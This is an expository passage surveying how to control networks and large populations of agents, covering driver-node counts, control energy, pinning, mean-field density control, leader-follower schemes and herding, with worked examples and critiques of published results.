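Each of the *N* state variables now describes one agent, for example the amount of work waiting at one of *N* machines. The entry *a*<sub>ij</sub> of *A* is the strength of agent *j*'s influence on agent *i*, and is zero if there is no link. Each column of *B* shows where one input signal enters the network. The controller can vary the signals in **u** freely over time.

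In the 1960s Rudolf Kalman proved that such a system is controllable exactly when the matrix

[*B*, *AB*, *A*²*B*, …, *A*^(*N*−1)*B*]

has *N* independent columns. The columns of *B* are the directions in which the controller can push the state at once. Those of *AB* are the directions in which the pushes carry the state after crossing one link, those of *A*²*B* after two links, and so on. Powers of *A* beyond *N* − 1 never add a new direction. If the columns do not cover all *N* dimensions, some combination of the agents' states is out of reach whatever signal the controller sends.

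In a chain of four agents, agent 1 influences 2, agent 2 influences 3, and agent 3 influences 4. The controller sends one signal to agent 1. If every influence has strength 1, the four columns are (1,0,0,0), (0,1,0,0), (0,0,1,0) and (0,0,0,1). These are independent, so one driver controls the whole chain.

Now let agent 1 be a hub that influences the other three directly. The columns become (1,0,0,0), (0,1,1,1), (0,0,0,0) and (0,0,0,0), and only two of them are independent. A signal sent to the hub changes all three outer agents, or leaves, by the same amount, so it can't raise one while lowering another. Sending separate signals to any two of the leaves adds the two missing directions, so this network needs three drivers: the hub and two leaves.

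### Counting drivers from the map

Kalman's test is impractical for large networks. It requires knowing the strength of every link, and rounding errors make the high powers of *A* inaccurate. It also checks only one set of drivers at a time, and a network of 100 agents has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets.

C.-T. Lin found a way round the first difficulty in 1974. A network is structurally controllable if at least one set of strengths for its existing links passes Kalman's test. Almost every other set then passes too, and the exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. Lin proved that a network is structurally controllable unless its map contains an agent that no signal can reach or a dilation, which is a group of agents with fewer sources of influence between them than members, such as three leaves that all depend on one hub.

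Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011), in *Controllability of complex networks*, turned this into a count. A matching is a set of links in which no two share a start and no two share an end. If |*M*\*| is the number of links in the largest matching, the minimum number of drivers is

*N*<sub>D</sub> = max(*N* − |*M*\*|, 1).

To avoid a dilation, every agent needs its own source of influence, either another agent or an input. At most |*M*\*| agents can have a source inside the network, so the controller must supply at least *N* − |*M*\*| inputs.

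That many inputs are also enough. Each agent has at most one matching link coming in and one going out, so the matching links form separate paths and closed loops. A signal at the start of each path travels along it as in the chain. A closed loop has no start, but it can share a signal that the controller already uses elsewhere. If the matching consists only of loops, *N* − |*M*\*| is zero but the controller still needs one signal, which is why the formula includes the "max".

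In the chain, all three links belong to the matching, so *N*<sub>D</sub> = 4 − 3 = 1. In the hub network, all three links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one of them and *N*<sub>D</sub> = 4 − 1 = 3. It can be any of the three, so there are three equally good sets of drivers. A standard algorithm finds a largest matching in time proportional to √*N* times the number of links, according to *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (2016), so the count is feasible for networks with many thousands of members.

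Strictly, *N*<sub>D</sub> counts independent signals. In a network with loops, one signal may have to enter at several agents, and *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) states that the number of signals and the number of agents receiving them can be arbitrarily far apart. The number of agents receiving signals matters more to someone who has to get access to each of them.

### Real networks

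Liu and colleagues applied the formula to 37 networks and found that gene networks mostly needed many drivers and social networks mostly needed few. They had reasoned that the reverse might be true, because gene networks exist to regulate cells and might have evolved to need few drivers, while people resist control.

| Network | Members | Links per member | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene regulation in yeast | 4,441 | 2.9 | 96.5% |
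| Gene regulation in the bacterium *E. coli* | 1,550 | 2.2 | 89.1% |
| Votes among Wikipedia users | 7,115 | 14.6 | 66.6% |
| Texas power grid | 4,889 | 1.2 | 32.5% |
| Neurons of the worm *C. elegans* | 297 | 7.9 | 16.5% |
| Trust among users of the website Slashdot | 82,168 | 11.5 | 4.5% |
| Staff of a manufacturing firm | 77 | 28.9 | 1.3% |

In the manufacturing firm, the 1.3% who must be driven is one person. Liu and colleagues concluded that a few individuals could in principle control everybody in several social networks. But this doesn't hold for all social networks, since control requires driving two-thirds of the members in the Wikipedia network and 55% in a network of trust among users of the review site Epinions.

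The number of links each member has explains the results better. Sparse, uneven networks contain many structures like the hub with its leaves, which require many drivers. In a large random network, the share of drivers falls roughly as *e*^(−*k*/2), where *k* is the average number of links per member, counting both incoming and outgoing links. Raising *k* from 10 to 20 cuts the share from about 0.7% to about 0.005%.

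Liu and colleagues also shuffled the links while keeping each member's number of incoming and outgoing links, and the number of drivers usually changed little. Slashdot was an exception, with its share of drivers rising from 4.5% to 27.8%. When they instead placed the links entirely at random, one driver was enough for the Wikipedia network. Drivers also tend not to be the best-connected members, because a signal sent to a hub cannot control the leaves that depend on it independently of one another.

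All these figures assume that the links in the maps represent influence. A vote or a declaration of trust shows that one user has an opinion of another, but not that the second user's state affects the first user's in proportion, as the linear model requires.

### What the agents do on their own

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) objected in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks* that the count depends on an unstated assumption. Unless the map includes a link from a member to itself, in the model that member's state changes only under outside influence. In reality, proteins break down and neurons return to their resting activity on their own. If no member has a link to itself, the diagonal of *A* contains only zeros, so the matrix's eigenvalues (the rates at which patterns of disturbance grow or fade) add up to zero. They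 therefore cannot all be negative, so the network can never settle by itself after a disturbance, although many natural systems do.

Cowan and colleagues therefore gave each member its own decay rate, which appears on the map as a link from the member to itself. No two of these links share a start or an end, so together they form a matching that covers the whole network, and *N*<sub>D</sub> falls to 1 whatever the other links are. The single signal must enter at enough members that every other member is downstream of at least one of them.

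This works in the hub network if the three leaves return to rest at different speeds, because they then respond differently to the same signals from the hub. A quick burst and a long, gentle push move the leaves to different relative positions, so the controller can combine such signals to bring each leaf to a chosen position.

But the decay rates must differ between members. Liu and Barabási point out that giving every member the same rate *w* leaves the result of Kalman's test unchanged, because the second block of columns becomes *AB* + *wB*, which adds only multiples of columns already there, and the later blocks behave the same way. When the strengths and rates are known exactly, the number of signals needed equals the largest number of independent eigenvectors that share one eigenvalue. For the hub network, this gives the following results.

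| Decay rates of the three leaves | Signals needed | Where they enter |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 3 | The hub and two leaves |
| Two the same, one different | 2 | The hub and one of the two similar leaves |
| All different | 1 | The hub |

*Individual dynamics induces symmetry in network controllability* (2014) finds the same tendency in large networks, where greater diversity in the members' own dynamics reduces the number of drivers. With only two kinds of member, the number is lowest when each makes up half the network. Researchers studying the nervous system of *C. elegans* could justify the matching count by assuming that all its cells behave alike. According to *Caenorhabditis elegans and the network control framework* (2018), the more realistic case, in which every cell differs, was still unexplored.

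Both sides are right under their own assumptions, but neither set of assumptions fits a population of artificial agents well. Many such agents may be copies of one program, with identical responses and link strengths. Structural controllability treats such numerical coincidences as exceptions. If each of *N* agents influences all the others with exactly equal strength, the controller needs *N* − 1 signals, whereas the matching formula gives one. Two copies that receive the same inputs will always move together, so the controller can separate them only by giving them different inputs.

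Not every symmetry prevents control. *Observability and Controllability of Nonlinear Networks* (2013) reports calculations for small networks of simulated neurons. When two neurons were mirror images, the neuron between them could not control the network at all. A rotational symmetry, in which each neuron occupied an equivalent position in a ring, did not prevent control.

Cowan and colleagues called it neither reasonable nor practical to conclude that one should try to control a real network with a single signal. They argued that a more important question is whether a system is almost uncontrollable. In the hub network, two leaves are controllable in theory unless their decay rates are exactly equal. But when the gap between those rates is already small, shrinking it tenfold makes the signal needed to separate the leaves about ten times larger.

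### How strong the signals must be

The usual measure of effort is control energy, the sum of the squared control signals over time. It can correspond to physical energy in an electrical circuit, but in a social or biological system it only measures how strongly the controller must intervene.

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, give the example of a chain of *n* agents in which each agent's state is half that of the preceding agent one step earlier. To bring the last agent to 1, the controller must give the first a push of 2^(*n*−1), which takes an energy of 4^(*n*−1). For four agents the push is 8 and the energy 64, while for 20 agents the push is more than 500,000 and the energy about 270 billion. The energy grows only because influence fades along the chain. If every agent passed on the full signal, the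 energy would be 1 at any length.

For stable networks in general, Yan and colleagues found that the control energy for the hardest target grows roughly as *e*^(*N*/*N*<sub>D</sub>), the same law as for the uncertainty of an estimate from few sensors. With a single driver, the energies for different targets in the same real network ranged over more than a hundred orders of magnitude. When the controller drives every member, the energy for the hardest target grows more slowly than the network.

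This formula describes how the energy grows and doesn't predict it for any one network, but it gives reason to doubt the earlier ranking. The networks that need the fewest drivers are the ones in which each driver has to control the most members. Slashdot has about 22 members for each driver and the manufacturing firm has 77, while the yeast network has barely one.

In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) calculated the best possible signals for the minimum set of drivers and checked whether each network reached its target with reasonable precision. Of the 18 real networks they tested, 15 did not. Among their random networks, those that needed the fewest drivers were generally the hardest to control in practice. They traced most of the energy needed for control to the longest chain between a driver and the agents that depend on it. In a simple chain,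 adding one signal near the middle reduced the energy by nearly seven orders of magnitude. With additional drivers, 17 of the 18 real networks became controllable.

Controlling a network faster also takes more energy. In *Controlling complex networks*, Yan, Ren and colleagues (2012) drove one member of a 20-member network and found that, for short control times, the worst-case energy was roughly inversely proportional to the 36th power of the time allowed, so halving the time multiplies the energy by about 70 billion. They explain that a controller with one driver must steer the other members indirectly, along roundabout routes.

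The energy objection has two good replies. One is to use more drivers than the minimum, but this can require many drivers. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved that, in stable networks whose links work equally in both directions, the number of drivers must grow in proportion to the size of the network to keep the worst-case energy constant. The other is to avoid the targets that take the most energy to reach. Yan and colleagues found that a system can be moved with little energy in about as many independent directions as it has drivers, which may be enough if it uses only a small part of its range. They also suggest that the directions requiring more energy may help keep a system out of states it should avoid.

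### Nonlinear agents

Real agents rarely respond linearly to their inputs. For example, a program might stay on one server until the queue passes a threshold, then switch to another. Liu and colleagues defended the linear model as a first step because a nonlinear system is controllable near an equilibrium if its linear approximation there is controllable.

A nonlinear system can be fully controllable even when its linear approximation is not. Liu and Barabási give the example of a car. In the linear approximation around a parked car with straight wheels, the driver can turn the wheels and move forwards or backwards, but the car can never move sideways or turn. Real drivers get into tight parking spaces by combining these movements. Mathematicians have found no general test for nonlinear systems as complete as Kalman's test for linear ones.

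Wang, Lai and colleagues (2011), in *Controllability of Complex Networks with Nonlinear Dynamics*, argued that nonlinearity usually makes control easier. They divide the path from the initial state to the target into many short steps and use a separate linear approximation for each. In these approximations, each agent's own dynamics act as a link from the agent to itself, and the strengths of these self-links are unrelated. A network whose links all run both ways therefore needs only one driver if each agent's state is a single number. In networks with one-way links, the number of drivers still depends on how the agents are connected. Three agents that influence a hub but receive nothing from it or from each other need three drivers, because no signal can travel between them.

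This argument requires the system to stay close to its intended path, because each approximation is good only near the point where it was made. But Liu and Barabási report a result by Sun and Motter that staying close to the path is impossible from almost every starting state of a linear system with fewer inputs than state variables. Even when the target is very close, the system may have to make a long detour to reach it. Such a detour would take a nonlinear system out of the region where the approximation holds. Wang and colleagues therefore show that a single driver passes a test at each step, but not that it can steer the system to its target.

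### Moving to a state the system already has

A controller rarely needs to reach every possible state. A grid operator wants all the generators to run at one frequency and does not need to be able to set each one to a different frequency. If the desired state is an attractor, the controller only has to bring the system into its basin of attraction, the set of states from which the system moves to the attractor on its own. Liu and Barabási mention returning a diseased cell to a healthy state as a possible application. Pinning control and feedback vertex sets are two methods for this easier task.

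Pinning control applies feedback to a few agents and relies on the links to bring the others into line. Let *s* be the state that all the agents should share, and let each agent obey

*x*<sub>i</sub>′ = *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) + *c* Σ<sub>j</sub> *a*<sub>ij</sub>(*x*<sub>j</sub> − *x*<sub>i</sub>) − *k*<sub>i</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *s*).

The first term describes what the agent does on its own, and the second pulls it towards the agents that influence it. The third is the controller's correction, and *k*<sub>i</sub> is zero for every agent the controller does not act on directly.

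Suppose the controller pins only the hub of the four-agent network, and that a small deviation from *s* grows at rate *r* in an isolated agent. The hub's deviation shrinks if *k* is greater than *r*. With links of strength 1, the leaves then follow the hub if *c* is also greater than *r*. One driver is then enough to bring all four agents to *s*, but the controller can't choose a separate state for each agent, which would take three drivers. The same two conditions are enough for a one-way chain of any length, though agents further down the chain take longer to reach *s*.

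Pinning requires fairly little knowledge. The controller must be able to measure the pinned agents, and every other agent must lie downstream of one of them. Pinning also requires knowing that the links pull agents together, and roughly how that pull compares with the agents' tendency to drift apart, but not the exact strength of each link. The target *s* must be a state that an undisturbed agent could maintain on its own, so it has to obey *s*′ = *f*(*s*). It need not be stable without control, because the feedback can stabilise it. If the agents respond to outdated information, however, too strong a correction can make them overshoot, like the programs that all switched servers at once.

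Feedback vertex sets are useful when agents have several attractors and do not simply pull one another together. A feedback vertex set is a group of agents whose removal leaves no closed loop of influence in the network. Suppose four firms can trade in an old or a new data format, and let *x*<sub>i</sub> be the share of its trades that firm *i* makes in the new one. Firm 1 is a hub that trades with the other three:

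*x*<sub>1</sub>′ = −*x*<sub>1</sub> + *g*(average of *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub>), and *x*<sub>i</sub>′ = −*x*<sub>i</sub> + *g*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) for the other three.

The function *g* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. With this curve, the system has two attractors, one with every firm using the old format and one with every firm using the new. Every loop of influence passes through firm 1, so firm 1 alone is a feedback vertex set. If the controller holds it at 1, the other firms move towards 1 and cover 95% of the distance in three units of time. When the controller stops holding firm 1, the influence of the other firms keeps it where it is.

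The method works because, once the loops are broken, the remaining agents can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones and on the agents the controller holds. If each agent's starting state eventually stops mattering once its inputs are fixed, the first agent in the order settles, then the second, and so on to the last. The controller has to hold its agents at the values they would have in the desired attractor or, if the attractor is a cycle, make them follow the same changes over time. It must also set any agent that no other agent influences, if that agent's state needs to change.

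This requires an accurate map of the network, including the direction of every link, and the target values for the driven agents. The controller doesn't need to know the laws governing the agents, as long as the agents settle when their inputs are fixed. It must also be able to override the driven agents completely, whereas pinning only adds a correction to what they already do.

Aiming for an attractor does not always reduce the number of drivers. If all four firms influenced one another, the controller would have to hold three of them to break every loop, whereas the matching formula gives one driver. In the manufacturing firm, where the average employee has links to 29 others, a feedback vertex set would probably include most of the 77 staff. Holding such a set guarantees success for every law of the right kind, so a controller who knows the actual law may need to hold fewer agents.

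### Agents that learn and rewire their links

All these methods assume that the map stays accurate for long enough to be used. Liu and colleagues found that most real networks had few or no critical links, meaning links whose loss would increase the number of drivers needed. But even if the number stays the same, the list of suitable drivers can change, so a controller may go on sending signals to the wrong agents.

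In small or sparse networks, a single change can defeat the controller. Suppose agent 3 in the four-agent chain stops following agent 2 and follows agent 1 instead. Agents 2 and 3 now share one source of influence, so full control takes two drivers instead of one. Pinning agent 1 still works, because every other agent remains downstream of it. If agent 2 in the original chain also starts responding to agent 4, agents 2, 3 and 4 form a loop that does not include agent 1. Holding agent 1 then no longer guarantees that the system reaches the desired attractor, since the other three may keep one another in their old state.

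Learning also changes the laws that govern how agents behave. An agent may discover that a pinned neighbour gives poor advice and begin to ignore it, or do the opposite of what it advises, as the program that exploited the two servers did. The pull that pinning relies on then disappears or reverses. Agents that all learn the same successful strategy become more alike, which makes them harder to move separately. Learning may also remove the target, because an attractor under the old strategies need not be one under the new.

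A controller can recalculate which agents to drive whenever it detects a change, and this works if agents learn and rewire much more slowly than the signals take effect. This condition is easy to meet on a motorway, where motorists change their habits over months and a speed limit acts within minutes. It fails in a market where programs can choose new trading partners between orders. Liu and Barabási discuss the control of adaptive networks only in the outlook of their review.

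## Can control be designed for the crowd instead of each agent?

Choosing driver nodes requires a map of every agent and its links, and working out what each agent should then do can be harder still. In *Optimal Control Strategies for Multi-Agent Sheep Herding*, Brown, Garrity and colleagues (2025) looked for the best routes for dogs to drive sheep into a pen. Each animal's position and velocity in two dimensions take four numbers, and the method adds a second variable for each, so *m* dogs and *n* sheep give 8(*m* + *n*) variables. That is 24 for two dogs and one sheep, and would be 880 for ten dogs and a hundred sheep. An approximate method coped with more animals, but the dogs often got stuck beside individual sheep, particularly when the sheep outnumbered them.

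Mean-field control avoids this growth. The designer replaces the individual agents with their density, meaning the number of agents per unit of length or area, and decides how the density should change. The equation for the density is no bigger for a million agents than for a hundred. di Bernardo reviews a family of such methods, which follow three steps that Nikitin, Canudas-de-Wit and Frasca proposed in 2022:

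1. Derive an equation for the density from the rules that the agents follow. Researchers call this step continuification.
2. Design a control that brings the density to the desired one.
3. Convert that control into an instruction for each agent.

While the system runs, the controller also has to estimate the current density from the agents' positions. Di Bernardo calls the translations from agents to density and from density to agents "converters".

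### Agents on a ring

*Continuification-based control of large multiagent systems in a ring* (2022) applies these steps to agents that move around a circle. Agent *i* has the angular position *x*<sub>i</sub> and obeys

*x*<sub>i</sub>′ = Σ<sub>j</sub> *f*(*x*<sub>i</sub> − *x*<sub>j</sub>) + *u*<sub>i</sub>.

The function *f* gives the velocity with which one agent pushes or pulls another at a given distance, and *u*<sub>i</sub> is the velocity the controller adds.

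Let *ρ* be the density at each point of the ring. Agents near a point drift with velocity *V* = *f* ∗ *ρ*, where the asterisk means adding up the pushes from all the agents around the ring. The density changes because agents flow in and out:

∂*ρ*/∂*t* = −∂(*ρV*)/∂*x* + *q*.

The control *q* is the rate at which the controller would add agents at each point if it could create and remove them. It can't, but assuming it can makes the calculation easier, and the third step turns *q* into movement.

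Now define the error as the desired density minus the actual density, *e* = *ρ*<sub>d</sub> − *ρ*, so that it is positive where there are too few agents. Let *V*<sub>d</sub> = *f* ∗ *ρ*<sub>d</sub> be the drift that the agents would have at the desired density, and let *V*<sub>e</sub> = *f* ∗ *e* be the difference between that drift and the actual one. The control law is

*q* = *Ke* − ∂(*eV*<sub>d</sub>)/∂*x* − ∂(*ρV*<sub>e</sub>)/∂*x*.

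The first term adds agents where there are too few and removes them where there are too many, in proportion to the error. The second stops the drift *V*<sub>d</sub> from carrying the error around the ring. The third cancels the extra flow that arises because the agents push one another differently when they are not yet where they should be.

To see the cancellation, suppose that the desired density is one that the agents would maintain or follow by themselves, so that ∂*ρ*<sub>d</sub>/∂*t* = −∂(*ρ*<sub>d</sub>*V*<sub>d</sub>)/∂*x*. Subtracting the equation for *ρ* gives

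∂*e*/∂*t* = −∂(*ρ*<sub>d</sub>*V*<sub>d</sub> − *ρV*)/∂*x* − *q*.

Since *ρ*<sub>d</sub> = *ρ* + *e* and *V* = *V*<sub>d</sub> − *V*<sub>e</sub>, the expression in brackets equals *eV*<sub>d</sub> + *ρV*<sub>e</sub>. The last two terms of *q* remove exactly these, which leaves

d*e*/d*t* = −*Ke*.

The error therefore shrinks at every point of the ring in proportion to *e*^(−*Kt*), where this *e* is the constant of about 2.718. If *K* is 1 per second, 37% of the error remains after one second and 5% after three.

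The assumption about the desired density rules out a stationary cluster of agents that repel one another, because such a cluster would spread out if left alone. For this target, the control law as written leaves a steady error of ∂(*ρ*<sub>d</sub>*V*<sub>d</sub>)/∂*x* divided by *K*. The designer can remove the error by adding ∂(*ρ*<sub>d</sub>*V*<sub>d</sub>)/∂*x* to *q*, since this term depends only on the target and on *f*.

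In the third step, the controller finds a velocity *U* at each point that changes the density as *q* would. The actual and desired densities contain the same number of agents, so *q* adds up to zero around the ring, and moving agents from one place to another is enough to produce the change. The velocity satisfies ∂(*ρU*)/∂*x* = −*q*, and each agent receives the velocity at its own position, *u*<sub>i</sub> = *U*(*x*<sub>i</sub>).

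For example, suppose 100 agents ignore one another and start evenly spread around the ring. The designer wants a gentle peak at *x* = 0, with density (100/2π)(1 + ½ cos *x*). Only the first term of the control law remains, and the starting velocity is −½ sin *x* radians per second when *K* = 1. An agent a quarter of the way round from the peak heads towards it at half a radian per second, while agents at the peak or directly opposite do not move. The half of the ring centred on the peak should end up with 66 agents instead of 50. According to the density equation, it has 60 after one second and 65 after three.

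On a flat surface, many flows produce the same change in density, because agents can also swirl without altering it. The designer has to choose one of these flows, and the simplest choice is the one without swirl.

### What the controller has to know

The cancellation uses the exact form of *f* and the error everywhere on the ring. *Continuification control of large-scale multiagent systems under limited sensing and structural perturbations* (Maffettone, Porfiri and di Bernardo, 2023) examines control without this knowledge. It proves that if each agent can sense only part of the ring, the density error still goes to zero, provided *K* is large enough for the size of the initial error. In simulations of 100 agents with *K* = 10, agents that could sense 40% of the ring did about as well as agents that could sense all of it.

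Unknown disturbances to the agents' velocities leave some error, but the researchers proved that it stays bounded and that a larger *K* makes it smaller. When they designed the control with the wrong *f*, the final mismatch was larger the more the assumed function differed from the true one. They also tried adding a term that accumulates past errors, as many industrial controllers do. This reduced the remaining error considerably in early simulations, but they did not prove that it would do so in general.

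In the theory, a larger *K* therefore helps with almost every problem. In practice, it requires the agents to move faster, and a real controller updates its instructions only at intervals. If a controller updates 20 times per second, each update multiplies the error by roughly 1 − *K*/20. At *K* = 20, the error disappears in one step. Above *K* = 40, the error changes sign and grows at each step, so the agents overshoot further each time. This is a worse version of what happened when all the programs switched servers at once.

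The controller also needs the density itself, which no single agent can see. *Decentralized Continuification Control of Multi-Agent Systems via Distributed Density Estimation* (Di Lorenzo, Maffettone and di Bernardo, 2025) offers one remedy, in which each agent keeps its own estimate of the whole density and repeatedly compares it with its neighbours' estimates. According to di Bernardo, the estimates come within a bounded error of the true density if messages can pass from any agent to any other, directly or through other agents. The agents then perform as well as they would with a central computer.

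In *A Distributed Bilevel Framework for the Macroscopic Optimization of Multi-Agent Systems* (Brumali, Carnevale and colleagues, 2026), the agents share less. They jointly estimate a few parameters that summarise the density, and move to improve the result. Each message's size depends on the number of parameters, not the number of agents. Brumali and colleagues proved that the method approaches states that no small adjustment can improve, although a very different arrangement might be better. They tested it only in simulation. Both methods assume that agents pass on honest estimates, which the designer of an open system can't guarantee.

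### A test with four robots and 96 simulated agents

Maffettone, Liguori and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed Reality Environment and High-Dimensional Continuification Control for Swarm Robotics*, tested density control on 100 agents. Four were physical two-wheeled robots, each about the size of a paperback, in an arena roughly two metres square. The other 96 were simulated. An overhead camera tracked the robots, and a central computer combined their positions with those of the simulated agents. The computer calculated the control 20 times per second and sent the robots their instructions by Wi-Fi.

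In each trial, the agents started on an even grid and had to form one or more stationary or moving clusters. Maffettone and colleagues summed the squared error over the arena and expressed it as a percentage of its largest value during the trial. The square root of that figure gives the remaining error itself, which is considerably larger as a percentage.

| Desired density | Squared error remaining | Error remaining |
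|---|---|---|
| One cluster, standing still | about 2% | about 14% |
| Four clusters, standing still | below 30% | below 55% |
| One cluster, moving | below 50% | below 71% |
| Two clusters, moving | about 50% | about 71% |

The agents formed recognisable clusters in every trial, but the error did not go to zero as it does in theory. Maffettone and colleagues give several reasons. The theory assumes a space whose opposite edges join up, as on the ring, and agents that can move in any direction, whereas the arena had edges and the robots had to turn before they could move sideways. The camera and motors were imprecise. Finally, 100 agents only approximate a density, and the theory's guarantee of zero error holds only for an infinite number of agents.

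di Bernardo's review describes this work as confirming the method for "up to 100 robots" and calls it a deployable technology. With four physical robots, that is too strong. The simulated agents obeyed the equations that the designer had assumed, so the experiment mainly tested how the method copes with a finite group, and only slightly how it copes with real machines. A central computer also did all the sensing and calculation, so the trials did not test the decentralised versions.

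### Between the density and the agents

The convergence proofs for the ring concern the density, and they hold for a population large enough to be described by one. A finite group is a set of separate points, so the controller estimates a density by replacing each point with a small smooth bump and adding up the bumps. Wide bumps can merge two clusters into one, and narrow bumps make every agent look like a separate cluster. The controller introduces further errors when it turns the velocity field into instructions for agents, which occupy only a few points in that field.

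di Bernardo considers certifying these converters the leading open problem and writes that their errors remain "largely unquantified". For a given number of agents, nobody can yet calculate in general how far the real group will stay from the density that the proofs describe. A designer can run simulations to find out for one system, but has no bound to rely on when conditions change.

Better converters may reduce the errors. In one alternative, which di Bernardo takes from optimal transport theory, the controller divides the space into one region per agent, each containing an equal share of the desired density. Each agent then heads for the centre of its own region. The controller chooses the regions to minimise the total squared distance the agents must travel. With 100 agents, each region contains 1% of the desired density, and no two agents are sent to the same place.

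Safety raises a similar difficulty because collisions happen between individuals, and limiting the average density does not prevent them. Two cars can touch even on a road that averages one car per ten metres. Di Bernardo and colleagues are developing filters that change the control only as much as needed to keep the density within safe limits, but that guarantee must also hold once the density control is converted into control of individual agents.

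### Leaders and followers

Under indirect control, the controller moves only the leaders, and the followers respond to them. Maffettone, Boldini and colleagues (2024), in *Leader-Follower Density Control of Spatial Dynamics in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems*, studied followers that wander at random and move away from leaders. Let *D* measure how strongly the followers wander, *ρ*<sub>F</sub> the desired density of followers and *ρ*<sub>L</sub> the density of leaders. The followers stay at the desired density if the leaders' push balances their tendency to spread out:

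*f* ∗ *ρ*<sub>L</sub> = *D* ∂(ln *ρ*<sub>F</sub>)/∂*x*.

Suppose the designer wants a cluster around *x* = 0 with density proportional to *e*^(*κ* cos *x*), where a larger *κ* means a tighter cluster. The leaders then have to produce the push −*Dκ* sin *x*, which points towards the cluster from both sides. For a typical repulsive *f*, the leader density that does this is

*ρ*<sub>L</sub> = *B* − (*Dκ*/*F*) cos *x*,

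where *F* is the integral of *f*(*y*) sin *y* around the ring and measures the strength of one leader's push. The leaders are therefore densest on the side opposite the cluster. The constant *B* places the same number of leaders everywhere and has no effect on the followers, because the pushes from either side cancel. But a density cannot be negative, so *B* must be at least *Dκ*/*F*, and the total number of leaders must be at least 2π*Dκ*/*F*. This is the minimum mass of leaders for that target. Followers that wander twice as strongly need twice as many leaders, and so does a cluster with twice the *κ*.

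The number of followers does not appear in the formula because, in this model, followers do not affect one another and a leader pushes every follower near it equally hard, however many there are. The formula would change if followers crowded one another or if a leader could push only a few of them.

Maffettone and colleagues designed two control schemes. In the first, the controller brings the leaders to the calculated density and keeps them there. The followers then approach the target from any starting density, although the controller never measures them. How well this works depends on how accurately the designer knows *D* and *f*. The second scheme, dual feedback, has an outer loop that measures the followers and adjusts where the leaders should be, and an inner loop that moves the leaders there. The controller scales the adjustment down whenever it would require a negative density of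 leaders somewhere.

Di Bernardo reports that in simulations with disturbances, dual feedback reduced the final error by up to 90% compared with the first scheme. The researchers proved that both schemes converge, but again only for infinitely large groups.

Until recently, the theory covered either leaders and followers without disturbances, or disturbances to a single population that the controller moved directly. Salzano, Maffettone and di Bernardo (2026) extended it to leaders and followers with disturbances in *Robust multi-scale leader–follower control of large multi-agent systems*. Their feedback law handles unknown disturbances as long as the controller knows a limit on their size. For agents that differ in speed or sensing range, di Bernardo describes a related approach that treats the differences as a disturbance. The error then has a known bound, which the designer can lower with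 a stronger control.

### Herders

In shepherding, a few herders indirectly control many agents by chasing them to a goal. Each herder has to choose which agent to chase, and that choice depends on where particular agents are, which makes it hard to write an equation for the density.

di Bernardo and colleagues dealt with this by smoothing the choice. In their model, a herder does not simply pick the agent furthest from the goal. It heads for a point just behind a weighted average of the agents it can sense, where an agent at distance *d* from the goal has a weight proportional to *e*^(*γd*). If *γ* is zero, all agents count equally. If *γ* is 1 per metre, an agent two metres further out counts about seven times as much, and for a very large *γ* only the furthest agent matters. From this rule they derived equations for the densities of herders and herd, which show when the herd stays spread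 out and when the herders confine it.

In *Shepherding and herdability in complex multiagent systems*, Lama and di Bernardo (2024) simulated herders that could sense only nearby agents and a herd that did not flock together by itself. The minimum number of herders grew as *N*^*α*, where *N* is the size of the herd and *α* is less than 1. If *α* were one half, for example, a herd four times as large would need only twice as many herders. This growth is slower than the proportional growth in drivers that some stable networks need for full control, but the herders have a less demanding task because they only have to bring the herd to one place.

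The number of herders needed rose sharply when the density of agents fell below a critical value. Lama and di Bernardo explain this with a network that, roughly speaking, links two agents if a herder dealing with one could find the other. In a dense herd, most agents belong to one large connected group, so a herder can move from one to the next. As the herd thins out, this group breaks into smaller ones, and a herder that has finished with one group may never find the others. More herders or longer-range sensors would help. The researchers supported this explanation with an equation for herders moving along a line, but the evidence for the scaling and the threshold is mainly numerical.

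All these herding results assume that agents run away from the herder. Strömbom, Hoitt and Cloud (2026), in *Re-Solving the Shepherding Problem*, simulated 46 agents, some of which followed the herder instead of fleeing. A standard herding algorithm delivered the whole group only if every agent fled, because a follower kept the herder from getting behind the group. An algorithm that had the herder lead without driving succeeded only if every agent followed.

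They then let the herder watch the nearest agent. If that agent was approaching, the herder led it to the goal. Otherwise, the herder went back to herding. With this rule, a single herder delivered all the agents whatever the mix, and given enough time it succeeded even when agents changed their behaviour at random every other step. The herder did not need to know in advance which agents would follow, but the simulation gave it every agent's position.

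### Agents that choose among options

A spatial density is useful when agents move gradually, as they do along a road or a ring. When agents instead switch between separate options, such as programs choosing among three servers, the share of agents on each option can replace the density, and the probability of switching can replace the velocity.

Researchers in swarm robotics already use descriptions of this kind. *Decentralized Control of Multi Agent Systems using Local Density Feedback* (Biswal, Elamvazhuthi and Berman, 2021) models each agent as a Markov process, in which the probabilities of its next move depend only on its present state. The designer controls the population by choosing those probabilities. *Density regulation of large-scale robotic swarm using robust model predictive mean-field control* divides the space into bins, takes the share of robots in each bin as the global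 state, and adds a random disturbance to the mean-field equation.

The result for the ring carries over to shares almost unchanged. Let *s*<sub>i</sub> be the actual share on option *i* and *d*<sub>i</sub> the desired one. Suppose each agent reconsiders at random moments, on average *K* times per minute, and then draws an option with probabilities equal to the desired shares. Agents leave option *i* at the rate *Ks*<sub>i</sub> and arrive at the rate *Kd*<sub>i</sub>, so

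*s*<sub>i</sub>′ = *K*(*d*<sub>i</sub> − *s*<sub>i</sub>),

and the error again falls in proportion to *e*^(−*Kt*). The controller doesn't have to measure anything, but the agents go on switching for ever, even after the shares are right.

Feedback prevents the needless switching. Agents on an overfull option leave at the rate *K*(*s*<sub>i</sub> − *d*<sub>i</sub>)/*s*<sub>i</sub> and choose among the underfull options in proportion to the shortage on each. The shares follow the same equation as before, but the switching stops at the target. Suppose 1,000 programs are split 60:30:10 among three servers, the designer wants a 40:30:30 split, and *K* is 0.1 per minute. About 19 programs move from the first server to the third in the first minute, and after ten minutes the split is roughly 47:30:23.

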